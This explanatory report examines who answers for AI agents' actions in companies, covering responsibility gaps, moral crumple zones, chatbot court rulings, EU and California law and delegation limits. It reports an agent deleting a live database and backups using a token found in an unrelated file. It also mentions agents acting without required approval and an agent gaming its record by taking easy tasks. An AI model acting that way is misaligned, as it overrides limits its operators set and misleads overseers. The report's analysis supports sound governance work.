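In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn while in use undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know what it will do and have some control over it. The manufacturer answers for defects, and the operator answers for misuse. But a learning machine's behaviour comes to depend on experience that neither of them chose, so neither can predict it well enough to deserve the blame. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

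Applied to the hotel claim, the argument would run as follows. The finance manager owns the agent but did not know that it would accept this receipt. The vendor didn't know either, and had never seen the company's policy. The project manager never saw the claim. If responsibility requires that someone could foresee and control this approval, no one inside the company or at the vendor meets the condition. (The engineer does, of course. The gap is easier to see if the engineer submitted the wrong receipt by mistake.)

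Many current agents fit Matthias's description only loosely. The model usually stays fixed between releases, although an agent may store notes from earlier work. The unpredictability comes mostly from the variety of cases and variation between runs, which a company can measure. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 claims a month under $500, averaging $200, and tests suggest it wrongly approves 1% of them. The finance manager can't predict which claims will go wrong, but can expect about ten wrong approvals a month, costing about $2,000. A manager who knows those figures and sets the limit at $500 has accepted that cost and can fairly be asked to justify it.

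Some therefore see the gap as only a failure to assign duties. The ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on human choices about responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. An article on AIhub similarly argues that when an agent deletes a live system, it uses permissions that a person defined, after training that people designed, in a deployment that someone authorised. Explaining the failure as "autonomous behavior" hides these decisions. In September 2026, 72% of an expert panel likewise agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers.

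An agent that chooses its own steps does something much like deciding, and controls written for software that follows a fixed script will miss many of its mistakes. A company can design controls for such agents and still expect a person to answer for the result.

The reply works well for accountability and less well for blame. A company can decide in advance that the finance manager will explain wrong approvals and correct them, but naming the manager in a chart doesn't make them culpable. If the manager tested the agent carefully, chose a sensible limit and watched the error rate, the $480 loss may be nobody's fault inside the company. The same is true when a careful clerk misses a good forgery, and companies accept that. It would be much harder to accept that nobody was to blame if the agent had sent a contractor into a dangerous building.

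### The problem of many hands

In practice, it is often hard to assign responsibility because too many people have each contributed a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it.

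Thompson preferred to consider each person separately, asking what they contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they were free to act differently. He rejected the idea that the official at the top should take responsibility for everything, because this can become a ritual that ends the inquiry without establishing who did what. He also rejected sharing responsibility among everyone, because no individual then has much to answer for.

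In the hotel claim, these questions make different people accountable for different things. The engineer lied, and the agent's failure to notice doesn't excuse the lie. The finance manager set the limit. An administrator may have connected the agent to the payment system but not to the hotel booking records, which would have shown the cancellation. The vendor may have advertised that the product could detect fraud, and a senior leader may have cut the number of expense clerks from six to one because of that advertising.

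A real case involved as many parties. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how PocketOS, which runs software for car rental companies, lost its live database and its backups in April. This seems to be the nine-second deletion described earlier. The founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a routine task to an agent in Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. By Crane's account, it searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

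Crane chose to use the agent, and someone left the token where the agent could find it. Cursor built the tool, Anthropic built the model, and Railway's system accepted the deletion. Each could blame the others with some justification. Aquino first writes that Crane accidentally deleted the database and then, "more precisely", that his agent did. The second version accurately describes the deletion itself, but it is less useful to a customer who wants to know which of these companies will make changes.

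### The moral crumple zone

When several parties could be held accountable for a failure, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

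Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a control-room light misled the operators about whether a valve had closed. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation. Public accounts of both accidents put much of the blame on human error. The operators and pilots did make errors, but the design of the systems had made those errors more likely.

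The earlier responsibility chart could create a small crumple zone of this kind because it makes the project manager accountable for claims that the agent approves alone. If the auditor's report concludes that she failed to control expenses, the $500 limit and the missing connection to the booking records may remain.

Adding a person at the end of the process doesn't necessarily establish accountability. Murugan Anandarajan of Drexel University writes in Stuff (2026) that people tend to get involved once a problem is visible, such as when a customer complains. They can then limit the damage, but they act as a safety valve rather than as accountable decision-makers.

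### Workers who answer for decisions they did not make

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) offers some of the best evidence that this happens in ordinary offices. The researchers spoke to 16 people who worked in the United States and had used an AI system in their jobs for at least three months. Six of them had healthcare jobs, while finance and management settings accounted for five each. The interviews took about 90 minutes at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers then compared who made each important decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences.

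They found AI in three roles. The last column below applies each role to the agents in a project.

| Role | Who decides | What falls to the worker | A project equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Checking the AI's output and owning the decision | An expense agent recommends and a manager approves |
| Arbiter | The AI | Explaining the decision to the people it affects | An expense agent rejects a claim and a clerk tells the engineer |
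| Manager | The AI sets the expected course | Following it, or justifying a departure | A schedule agent assigns tasks |

The doctors used AI assistants but made the final decisions themselves. They mostly wanted to know when the system might be unreliable. One radiologist wanted it to warn him if a scan did not match its training data.

The bank staff were in a worse position. They had to tell customers whether an automated system had approved or denied their loans. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker told the researchers. A loan officer could not explain why one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan and the other did not. Two branch managers thought the system had missed the context of bankruptcies that followed medical costs or natural disasters. They could do little to add that context or change the outcome.

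In the management cases, people could often depart from the system's output, but doing so had a downside. A recruiting director said that once the AI's recommendation appeared, choosing something else felt "like the decision that needs defending". A project manager with a schedule agent could easily end up in the same position. If she overrides the agent and the project slips, the error is hers alone, whereas she would have shared it with the software if she had followed the agent.

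Lee and colleagues call this pattern accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers stay accountable for outcomes after authority has shifted to the AI. (DeBardeleben's similar term concerns what the software itself lacks.) With only sixteen participants, the study can't show how common the pattern is. Each role came mainly from one line of work, so an apparent effect of the arbiter role could be an effect of working in a bank. The researchers did not interview the executives who chose the systems, and many of the systems were loan-scoring or scheduling software, not agents in this report's sense. However, the mechanism does not depend on the kind of AI, and an agent that can act in more systems would create more opportunities for it to occur.

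### Product managers who keep the accountability

In a larger study, people handled the problem more successfully. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, studied product managers at Microsoft between April and June 2025. A product manager decides what a software product should do and coordinates between the business, users and engineers, so the job overlaps with a project manager's. The researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one division and received 885 replies (17%). They also interviewed 15 people and, with consent, examined usage records for 731.

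Most of the delegated work was writing. Among people who did not manage others, 73% used generative AI to draft or refine documents, 52% to summarise them, and 12% for prototypes or code. In the same group, 81% agreed that generative AI often saved them time, and 47% said poor quality or inaccuracy limited their use of it.

The product managers decided what to delegate partly by asking what would happen to them if the work was wrong. They readily delegated meeting notes and formatting but were more reluctant to delegate product specifications. One had delegated a newsletter and described the AI as "now responsible but I am still accountable", because the newsletter went out under the manager's name. Another said that a person who makes a terrible mistake may go to jail, but an AI that does the same "doesn't care". A third wrote that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors",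 which became part of the paper's title.

These answers support DeBardeleben's account of deterrence fairly directly. The prospect of embarrassment made people check the AI's work before they sent it. But they could check it because the AI mostly produced drafts, which had no effect until a person sent them. One manager said they could not trust the output without a quick way to validate it. When an agent approves claims overnight, people who feel just as accountable have no chance to check its decisions before they take effect.

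Accountability can also shift to colleagues. One respondent complained that teammates had clearly passed on AI-generated work without revising it, leaving the respondent to fix it. A project manager could face the same problem when another department's agent charges costs to her project.

Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them, so its product managers may have more practice with them than most product managers do. People who replied may also hold stronger views than the 83% who did not. The study records what people believe about their accountability, not who actually had to explain a failure.

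### Who should answer?

Moore (2026), in *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*, reports IBM research that found many British businesses split on who is responsible for AI. Several answers are reasonable.

The project manager is the traditional choice. She knows whether the engineer needed to travel, she already answers for the project's budget, and people outside the project know to go to her. Professions work similarly. Hron (2026) observes in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* that a lawyer remains accountable for work an AI system does on her behalf. Hron, the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells such systems, presents the mismatch between who acts and who is accountable as an unsolved problem for prospective users. The lawyer can choose whether to rely on the system for a given client, whereas a project manager often inherits an agent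 that the finance department chose, cannot change its settings, and moves on when the project ends.

A named agent owner, such as the finance manager, avoids some of these difficulties. The finance manager remains when projects close, sees claims from all of them, and can notice that the agent keeps accepting receipts for cancelled stays. Anyone with a complaint has one person to call. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that speakers at a 2026 symposium also called for clear ownership of decisions in systems that use agents.

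The named owner risks becoming a liability buffer, a person whose main function is to take the blame. A company could create one just by adding a name to a register. One could test whether the finance manager has real control by asking whether they can see the agent's records, lower its limit, stop it without asking permission, and refuse to launch it. An owner who can do none of these things is still in a moral crumple zone.

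The owner also needs time to follow what the agents do. Fortune (2026) quotes an executive on companies that build "an agent here, an agent there, sometimes thousands", and a manager who owns 300 agents can't keep track of what they all do. A RACI chart isn't enough either. Deloitte notes that these charts presume static authority, and recommends that companies build override and escalation powers into the system.

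The case for holding senior leaders accountable is that their choices shape all the others. They decide whether to use agents, how many clerks to keep, and whether the agent owner gets a budget for testing. The World Economic Forum (2026) published advice that boards should make management defend one high-stakes decision by an agent, as if under legal scrutiny. If management can't trace the decision to defined objectives and human intent, the company should not be running the agent. The advice also includes an audit to find agents that staff have built informally. This seems a necessary start, since leaders can hardly answer for agents they don't know about.

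But senior leaders are far removed from decisions as small as approving a hotel receipt, and some may not understand the technology. In *Agentic AI is growing up, but who's accountable when it misbehaves?*, Kashyap quotes Jessica Constantinidis of the software company ServiceNow, who was surprised by how many senior leaders "didn't even know what prompting was". If the chief executive answers for every wrong approval, the result will probably be the ritual that Thompson described.

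Vendors are the best party to hold accountable for defects that their customers can't see or repair. If a product misreads the dates on a common type of hotel receipt, every customer has the same problem and only the vendor can fix it for all of them. *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable*, from MIT Sloan Management Review, asked a panel of experts a related question, and 73% agreed that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can be held accountable for how they develop their products. That covers how producers develop a model, but not everything customers do with it, such as setting the $500 limit or dismissing the clerks.

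That leaves the possibility that several parties answer together. It fits the facts best, since several parties did contribute, but shared accountability easily becomes an exchange of emails in which everyone explains why the matter belongs to someone else. PMI's rule that accountability is individual exists for good reason. The two can be reconciled if each person answers for a decision that was theirs to make. For the hotel claim, the division might be:

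| What the auditor wants to know | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the claim include a cancelled stay? | The engineer |
| Why could the agent approve $480 without checking for a refund? | The finance manager, as agent owner |
| Did the project need the trip? | The project manager |
| Why did one clerk remain to check the agent's work? | The senior leader who cut the posts |
| Why did the product miss a kind of fraud it claims to detect? | The vendor |

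The auditor should not have to work out alone how responsibility is divided. One person still has to collect the answers, recover the money and make sure that somebody changes the agent, and the finance manager is the natural choice. The finance manager should therefore become accountable for automatic approvals when the company grants the agent its $500 limit. The project manager should remain accountable only if the company gives her a way to see those claims and stop the payments.

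## Who is legally liable for what an agent does?

A company can make its finance manager accountable for an expense agent, but an outsider who loses money because of the agent can still sue someone else. Liability depends on statutes, contracts and earlier rulings, and it usually falls on the organisation that deployed the agent. That organisation may then find it hard to pass the loss on to the agent's vendor.

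### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another party, the principal. When a purchasing officer orders steel for her employer, the employer, not the officer, owes the price. This arrangement assumes that the agent is a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can own property, make contracts and be sued.

An AI agent is not a legal person. Cripps, a British law firm, describes an AI system as an instrument through which its user acts. On this view, when a company's agent accepts a supplier's terms, the company itself has accepted them, even if nobody there read them, provided the supplier took reasonable steps to disclose them.

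The difference between a human agent and an AI agent matters when the agent exceeds its authority. A purchasing officer who orders steel without authority may have to compensate the supplier herself. An AI agent has no money, so the supplier must recover its loss from the company or bear it.

### Contracts and apparent authority

Laws on contracts made by software predate AI agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly all US states have adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person knew what the software did or reviewed the terms. So if a company's schedule agent books a crew through a supplier's ordering system, the company will normally owe the price.

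Liability is harder to settle when an agent makes a mistaken deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange broke its contract with a seller by reversing automated trades made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether there had been a mistake, the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind, because the software followed fixed rules. That approach fits an AI agent poorly, since the person who set it up may never have thought about anything like the deal it made.

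A company might also object that it never allowed the agent to place the order. This may not help, because the law recognises apparent authority as well as actual authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University student law journal, explains that actual authority is what the company permitted, such as the limits in the agent's settings, while apparent authority is what the company's own conduct leads a reasonable outsider to believe it permitted. In one of the article's examples, a British business's chatbot gave a customer a code for an 80% discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so the dispute did not settle whether the business had to honour the code.

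Suppose a company limits its schedule agent to commitments of up to $5,000. A contractor has followed the agent's instructions for six months, and the company has paid every invoice. If the agent then issues a $12,000 instruction, a court could well find that the contractor was entitled to trust it, because the contractor could not see the limit. The company would be safer if its contract with the contractor required the project manager's signature for any commitment above $5,000. The doctrine that protects the contractor's trust, apparent authority, strictly concerns agents who are persons, so a court might instead treat the message as the company's own, with much the same result.

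### What courts have decided about chatbots

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot that only gave information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy, stated on another page of the website, excluded applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

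The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it;
- this reliance caused a loss.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found all of these. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

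Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity", whereas it was just part of the airline's website. (The phrase is his summary of the argument, although the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, repeats a news report that attributes it to the airline.)

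A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the judgment is confined to its own case. Moffatt complained only about what the chatbot wrote, so Rivers did not have to consider software that places orders or moves money.

A German court reached a similar result on 12 May 2026 in a case against a cosmetic surgery clinic. The clinic used a chatbot to answer questions and schedule appointments (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). The chatbot described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither of them held. CMS, another law firm, reports that the clinic denied responsibility for the chatbot's statements. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making the claims. The order was made under unfair competition law, did not award damages, and was not yet final in June.

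In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in January 2026 for the developer of an AI system that had invented a university campus. A user named Liang had asked the system about the university. Gowling WLG reports that the system then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if its answer proved wrong. Liang sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that the AI "does not possess civil subject status" and so could not make a binding promise. Nor had the developer authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. The court required proof of fault and dismissed the claim. Neither side appealed.

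These results can be reconciled. Air Canada and the clinic put chatbots on their own websites to tell customers about their own services. The Chinese developer offered a general research tool, which a sensible user is unlikely to expect to settle compensation claims. A schedule agent that a company has connected to its contractors' inboxes is much more like Air Canada's chatbot.

### Negligence and the missing employee

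Someone who has no contract with the company will usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. With a schedule agent, the failure might be letting it write to contractors before testing it. If the logs show that the agent confused two sites in March and again in May, and the company changed nothing in between, the company would have trouble defending itself.

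Employers must also pay for wrongs that their staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. This vicarious liability does not easily apply to an AI agent, which is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong. A court would have to find a careless person, such as an administrator who gave the agent the wrong permissions, and hold the employer liable for that person's mistake.

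If a well-trained clerk carelessly releases a delivery at the wrong time and damages a neighbour's property, the employer is liable, but if a well-tested agent makes the same mistake and no person was careless, the neighbour may have no claim in negligence. A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing the clerk with an agent, which is hard to justify. The rulings on chatbots do not settle this point.

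### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code that has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the current text, given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI covers both the expense agent and the schedule agent, so the law applies to the company that uses them as well as the vendor.

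The committee analysing the bill knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. Business groups worried that the bill might also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others, but the final text expressly permits it. A company may not defend itself by arguing that its agent chose the wrong site on its own, but it may show that the contractor had the right address on a signed work order.

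The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow, which seems right. Plaintiffs must still prove every part of their claim, so the law does not help the neighbour who cannot identify anyone who was careless.

### Product liability in the European Union

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and counts AI providers as manufacturers. According to Reed Smith, member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

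A product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

The directive does not cover most of what goes wrong with expense and schedule agents. It compensates only harm to natural persons, and that harm must be death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss is not covered. A company therefore can't use the directive to recover a wrongly approved $480 hotel claim or the cost of a missed deadline. It would not have helped PocketOS, the car-rental software company whose database an agent deleted, even if the company had been in Europe.

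The result changes if someone gets hurt. Suppose a defect in the schedule agent sends an electrician into a building while the power is still on, and the electrician is injured. The electrician could claim compensation from the agent's maker, and no contract could limit that claim. A court could also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looked plausible.

The company using an agent might itself be the manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a company can also become liable as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a purchased product outside the original maker's control. Changing a spending limit would probably not count as a substantial modification, but turning an agent that only reads the schedule into one that directs workers on site might.

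### The duties of deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which regulates how companies make and use AI, calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the part of the Act that sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

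Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does to people. At work, the category covers systems that make decisions on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Employment* gives examples, which suggest the following classification:

| What the agent does | Closest comparison | High-risk? |
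|---|---|---|
| Checks claims against expense policy | A travel planner that respects the company's price limits | Probably not |
| Scores employees on how suspicious their past claims look | The general rule on monitoring workers' behaviour | Probably |
| Warns the project manager about late tasks | A parcel tracker that reports problems to the employee in charge | Probably not |
| Assigns tasks according to how quickly each person finished earlier ones | A law firm's system that allocates cases using turnaround times and other behaviour | Yes |

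A schedule agent can move into the high-risk category when someone connects it to one more data source. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, routine tools with little impact can fall outside the category. However, a system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability, cannot use the Act's exemptions.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for workplace systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that most of the Act's transparency duties kept their original date. Deployers of any AI system must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy; the earlier, stricter duty was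 to ensure it.

The Act works mainly through regulators and fines. It does not give a contractor a claim for money lost because of a bad instruction, although a breach of the Act's duties might help prove negligence under national law.

### How contracts move the loss

Most losses from project agents are financial and fall on businesses, so the contracts between those businesses matter more than the new statutes. Three kinds of clause do most of the work:

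- **Warranty.** The vendor promises something about the product, for instance that it will perform as its documentation describes. If it does not, the customer can claim.
- **Indemnity.** One party promises to cover certain losses of another, often those that arise when an outsider sues. AI vendors commonly offer indemnities for copyright claims, which are no use when an agent sends a crew to the wrong building.
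- **Liability cap.** The contract sets the most that a party must pay, whatever the loss.

Liability caps can leave the customer with most of the loss. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that found standard vendor contracts limit damages to 12 months of fees. Goryachev doesn't identify the report, so the figure is best treated as an illustration. He also writes that corporate legal and purchasing teams now demand a way to shut the agent off, audit trails and advance notice of model changes. These terms make errors easier to stop and to prove, but they do not raise the cap.

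### A wrong instruction that costs $50,000

Suppose the payroll project includes new time clocks for the company's warehouses. The company has hired a contractor to install them, and the company's schedule agent emails instructions to the contractor each week. The agent confuses two warehouses with similar codes and sends the crew to one that the company is about to close. The crew installs the clocks there. Labour and travel cost $38,000, and removing the clocks and repairing the walls costs another $12,000.

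The contractor's best claim is against the company under their contract, because the contractor did the work that the company's system ordered. The claim is strongest if the contract names the agent's account as the channel for instructions, or if the company has paid for earlier work the agent ordered. It is weaker if the contract requires the project manager's signature for any change of site. The company could also argue that the contractor should have questioned an instruction to fit new equipment in a building with a closing notice on the door.

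If the contractor wins in full, the company owes $50,000 and will look to the vendor. Suppose it pays the vendor $1,500 a month and the contract caps damages at a year's fees:

12 × $1,500 = $18,000

$50,000 − $18,000 = $32,000

Even if a vendor update caused the confusion and broke a warranty, the company would still bear $32,000 of the loss. It might bear all $50,000 if the contract excludes indirect losses and a court counts the contractor's bill as one. If the error came from the company's own outdated list of warehouses, the vendor probably broke no promise, and the company bears the full amount.

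| Who claims from whom | Basis | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor from company | Contract, or negligent misrepresentation | Up to $50,000, less if the contractor should have noticed |
| Company from vendor | Warranty | Up to $18,000 if the product was at fault, otherwise nothing |
| Contractor from vendor | Negligence | Difficult, because they have no contract and the loss is purely financial |
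| Vendor from model developer | Their own contract | Depends on its terms, which may include another cap |

The contractor has no claim under the EU directive in this case, because it is a business and nobody was hurt. In California, neither the company nor the vendor could defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but the table would otherwise be much the same.

The table omits the project manager because her employer would rarely sue her for an ordinary mistake, and many legal systems restrict such claims. The company could still discipline her, which would put her in a moral crumple zone if she had no control over the agent.

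The company could negotiate a higher cap before signing. A $100,000 cap would let it recover the whole loss from a vendor at fault, but a vendor earning $18,000 a year has little reason to accept that risk without charging more. Limiting what the agent can order would probably be cheaper.

### Proposals to change the law

**Legal personality for AI.** In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons". Companies already provide a precedent for non-human legal persons. An agent with its own insurance fund could compensate the contractor without anyone having to identify a careless employee.

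The main objection to making an agent a legal person is that those who profit from it could avoid liability for the harm it does. The California committee's analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns of this. If the agent's fund held $10,000, the contractor would lose $40,000 while the company kept the money it saved on schedulers. Lawmakers could instead require companies to insure their agents, which would provide the fund without creating a new kind of legal person.

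Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would then answer for an AI agent's contracts and mistakes as it does for those of a human agent. This would do much to close the gap in liability that opens when an AI agent replaces a clerk.

But agency law also protects principals, who generally are not liable for acts outside an agent's actual and apparent authority. The victim can then still pursue a human agent, but not an AI agent. Holding companies liable for their agents might also be harsh on a small company whose agent fails because of a defect only the vendor could have found, especially if the vendor's liability is capped at a few months' or a year's fees.

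SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a proposal by a group at Harvard to sort AI agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves. Liability would fall on whoever actually controls the agent. The proposal is appealing because control varies so much between deployments. For example, a vendor that runs an agent entirely on its own servers, with settings that customers cannot change, has more power to prevent errors than one that only supplies a model.

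However, control is often divided. In the warehouse example, the vendor controls the software, the company controls the permissions and the list of sites, and the model developer controls the model. The contractor can't see any of this, so it might have to sue all three to learn which one to blame. Under this rule, a company could also reduce its liability by supervising its agent less, unless courts counted the control it should have had.

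The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. This would have helped claimants who couldn't examine how the system worked. Claimants would still have had to prove the fault itself, so the presumption would not have helped where a well-tested agent failed. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement on it.

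**Protection for certified systems.** The California committee's analysis also describes SB 813, a 2025 bill that would have created a presumption against liability for AI that a private body had certified. A company could challenge the vendor's certificate but would start at a disadvantage. Certification might encourage vendors to test their products, but no certifier could have known that a customer would give two warehouses nearly identical codes.

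## How is authority delegated to an agent, and how are its limits chosen?

A company can avoid many losses like the $50,000 warehouse mistake by deciding in advance what its agent may do without asking. Companies have long made the same decision about their staff, and some of what they have learned applies to agents.

### How organisations delegate among people

The most familiar tool is a spending limit. A project manager might approve purchases of up to $1,000 and a department head up to $10,000, with anything larger left to the finance director. People usually cannot delegate more authority than they hold, so this project manager could not let an agent commit $5,000. Splitting a $3,000 purchase into three to stay within the limit is usually forbidden too.

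The person with the right to decide may still have little influence on the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the decision real authority. In their economic model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and more effort raises either probability. A boss who knows the answer picks the project she prefers. A boss who doesn't know accepts the subordinate's proposal, since she would probably do worse by choosing blindly. The subordinate has no formal authority, but effectively decides in this share of cases:

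(1 − E) × e

Suppose a schedule agent has an informed proposal nine times out of ten, and the project manager has time to study one case in ten. The agent then effectively decides (1 − 0.1) × 0.9, or 81%, of cases, even though every proposal needs her approval.

The manager's span of control, the number of subordinates she supervises, affects E because they compete for her attention. If she has five hours a week to review 50 proposals from one agent, she can spend six minutes on each. With four such agents, she can spend only 90 seconds on each proposal. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who first get involved when they receive the annual report and then usually have to accept it.

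In the model, a manager may also hand over formal authority deliberately to encourage initiative, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, so that subordinates can expect their work to count. This reasoning doesn't seem to apply to an AI agent, which doesn't lose heart when a manager rejects its proposals. A company that gives an agent formal authority gains speed and saves its reviewers' time, but it should not expect the agent to become more diligent, and it has no such reason to overload the reviewers.

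Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, which falls between prior approval and full delegation. The subordinate acts first, and the boss can step in afterwards at some cost, so she does it only when the mistake is serious enough to justify it. An expense agent works this way if an auditor samples its approvals each month. The arrangement depends on being able to undo the action. The company can probably recover $480 from an engineer, but it cannot get back the week a crew wasted at the wrong warehouse.

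### Which tasks should an agent do alone?

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, list eleven features of a task that bear on how to delegate it. They include its complexity, its duration and how much private information it requires. For a project team, three of the features matter most:

- **Criticality** is how bad the consequences of failure would be.
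- **Verifiability** is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result.
- **Reversibility** is how far someone can undo the effects.

Applied to the two agents in a project, these features suggest quite different limits for actions that might appear on the same screen:

| Action | Criticality | Verifiability | Reversibility | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that the schedule index has fallen | Low | High, since anyone can redo the sum | High | Act alone |
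| Approve a $60 taxi claim | Low | High, if a trip record exists | Fairly high | Act alone, up to a total |
| Estimate how much of the records work is done | Medium | Low | High | Propose |
| Send a crew to a site | High | High, if the site list is right | Low once the crew leaves | Wait for approval |

A company can sometimes change the task instead of restricting the agent. If the payment system pays approved claims overnight, an approval is easy to reverse until that evening. Holding payments for three days would give a clerk more time to catch a mistake. The company can also make a task easier to check. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can check its result precisely, and otherwise dividing it until that is possible. For example, "list the entries that the payroll clerk has not confirmed" is easier to check than "get the employee records finished."

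They also borrow from organisation theory the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, they argue, safety training and system instructions set this range, and a model complies with anything that doesn't clearly break a rule. This uncritical compliance becomes more dangerous when agents pass work to one another, because each instruction can look harmless to the agent that receives it. For example, a project manager might ask for a better schedule index by Friday, an orchestrator might turn this into "update the April plan", and another agent might then change the baseline.

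One proposed remedy is "cognitive friction", in which an agent stops to question a request that is permitted but ambiguous in context. People who approve an agent's work also have a zone of indifference, a range of requests they accept without question, and may need to write down a reason before they approve something important. But constant requests for reasons would teach them to approve without looking, so the friction should increase with the stakes and the uncertainty. This is sensible but hard to get right. In CoworkerBench, some agents acted without the approval they needed, and others waited past known deadlines.

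For longer chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or halt and ask a person for fresh authority. Software has no assets to cover liability, so inside a single company only the second option is much use.

The framework gives an agent more authority as it builds a good record. An untrusted agent would face caps on transaction values and mandatory oversight, and a reliable one would face fewer checks. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its record by taking only easy tasks. A good record can also be misleading when the agent isn't gaming it, since an expense agent that has processed 1,000 taxi receipts correctly may still mishandle a foreign hotel bill. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that very simple, low-stakes tasks should skip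 these procedures because the overhead would outweigh the value of the task.

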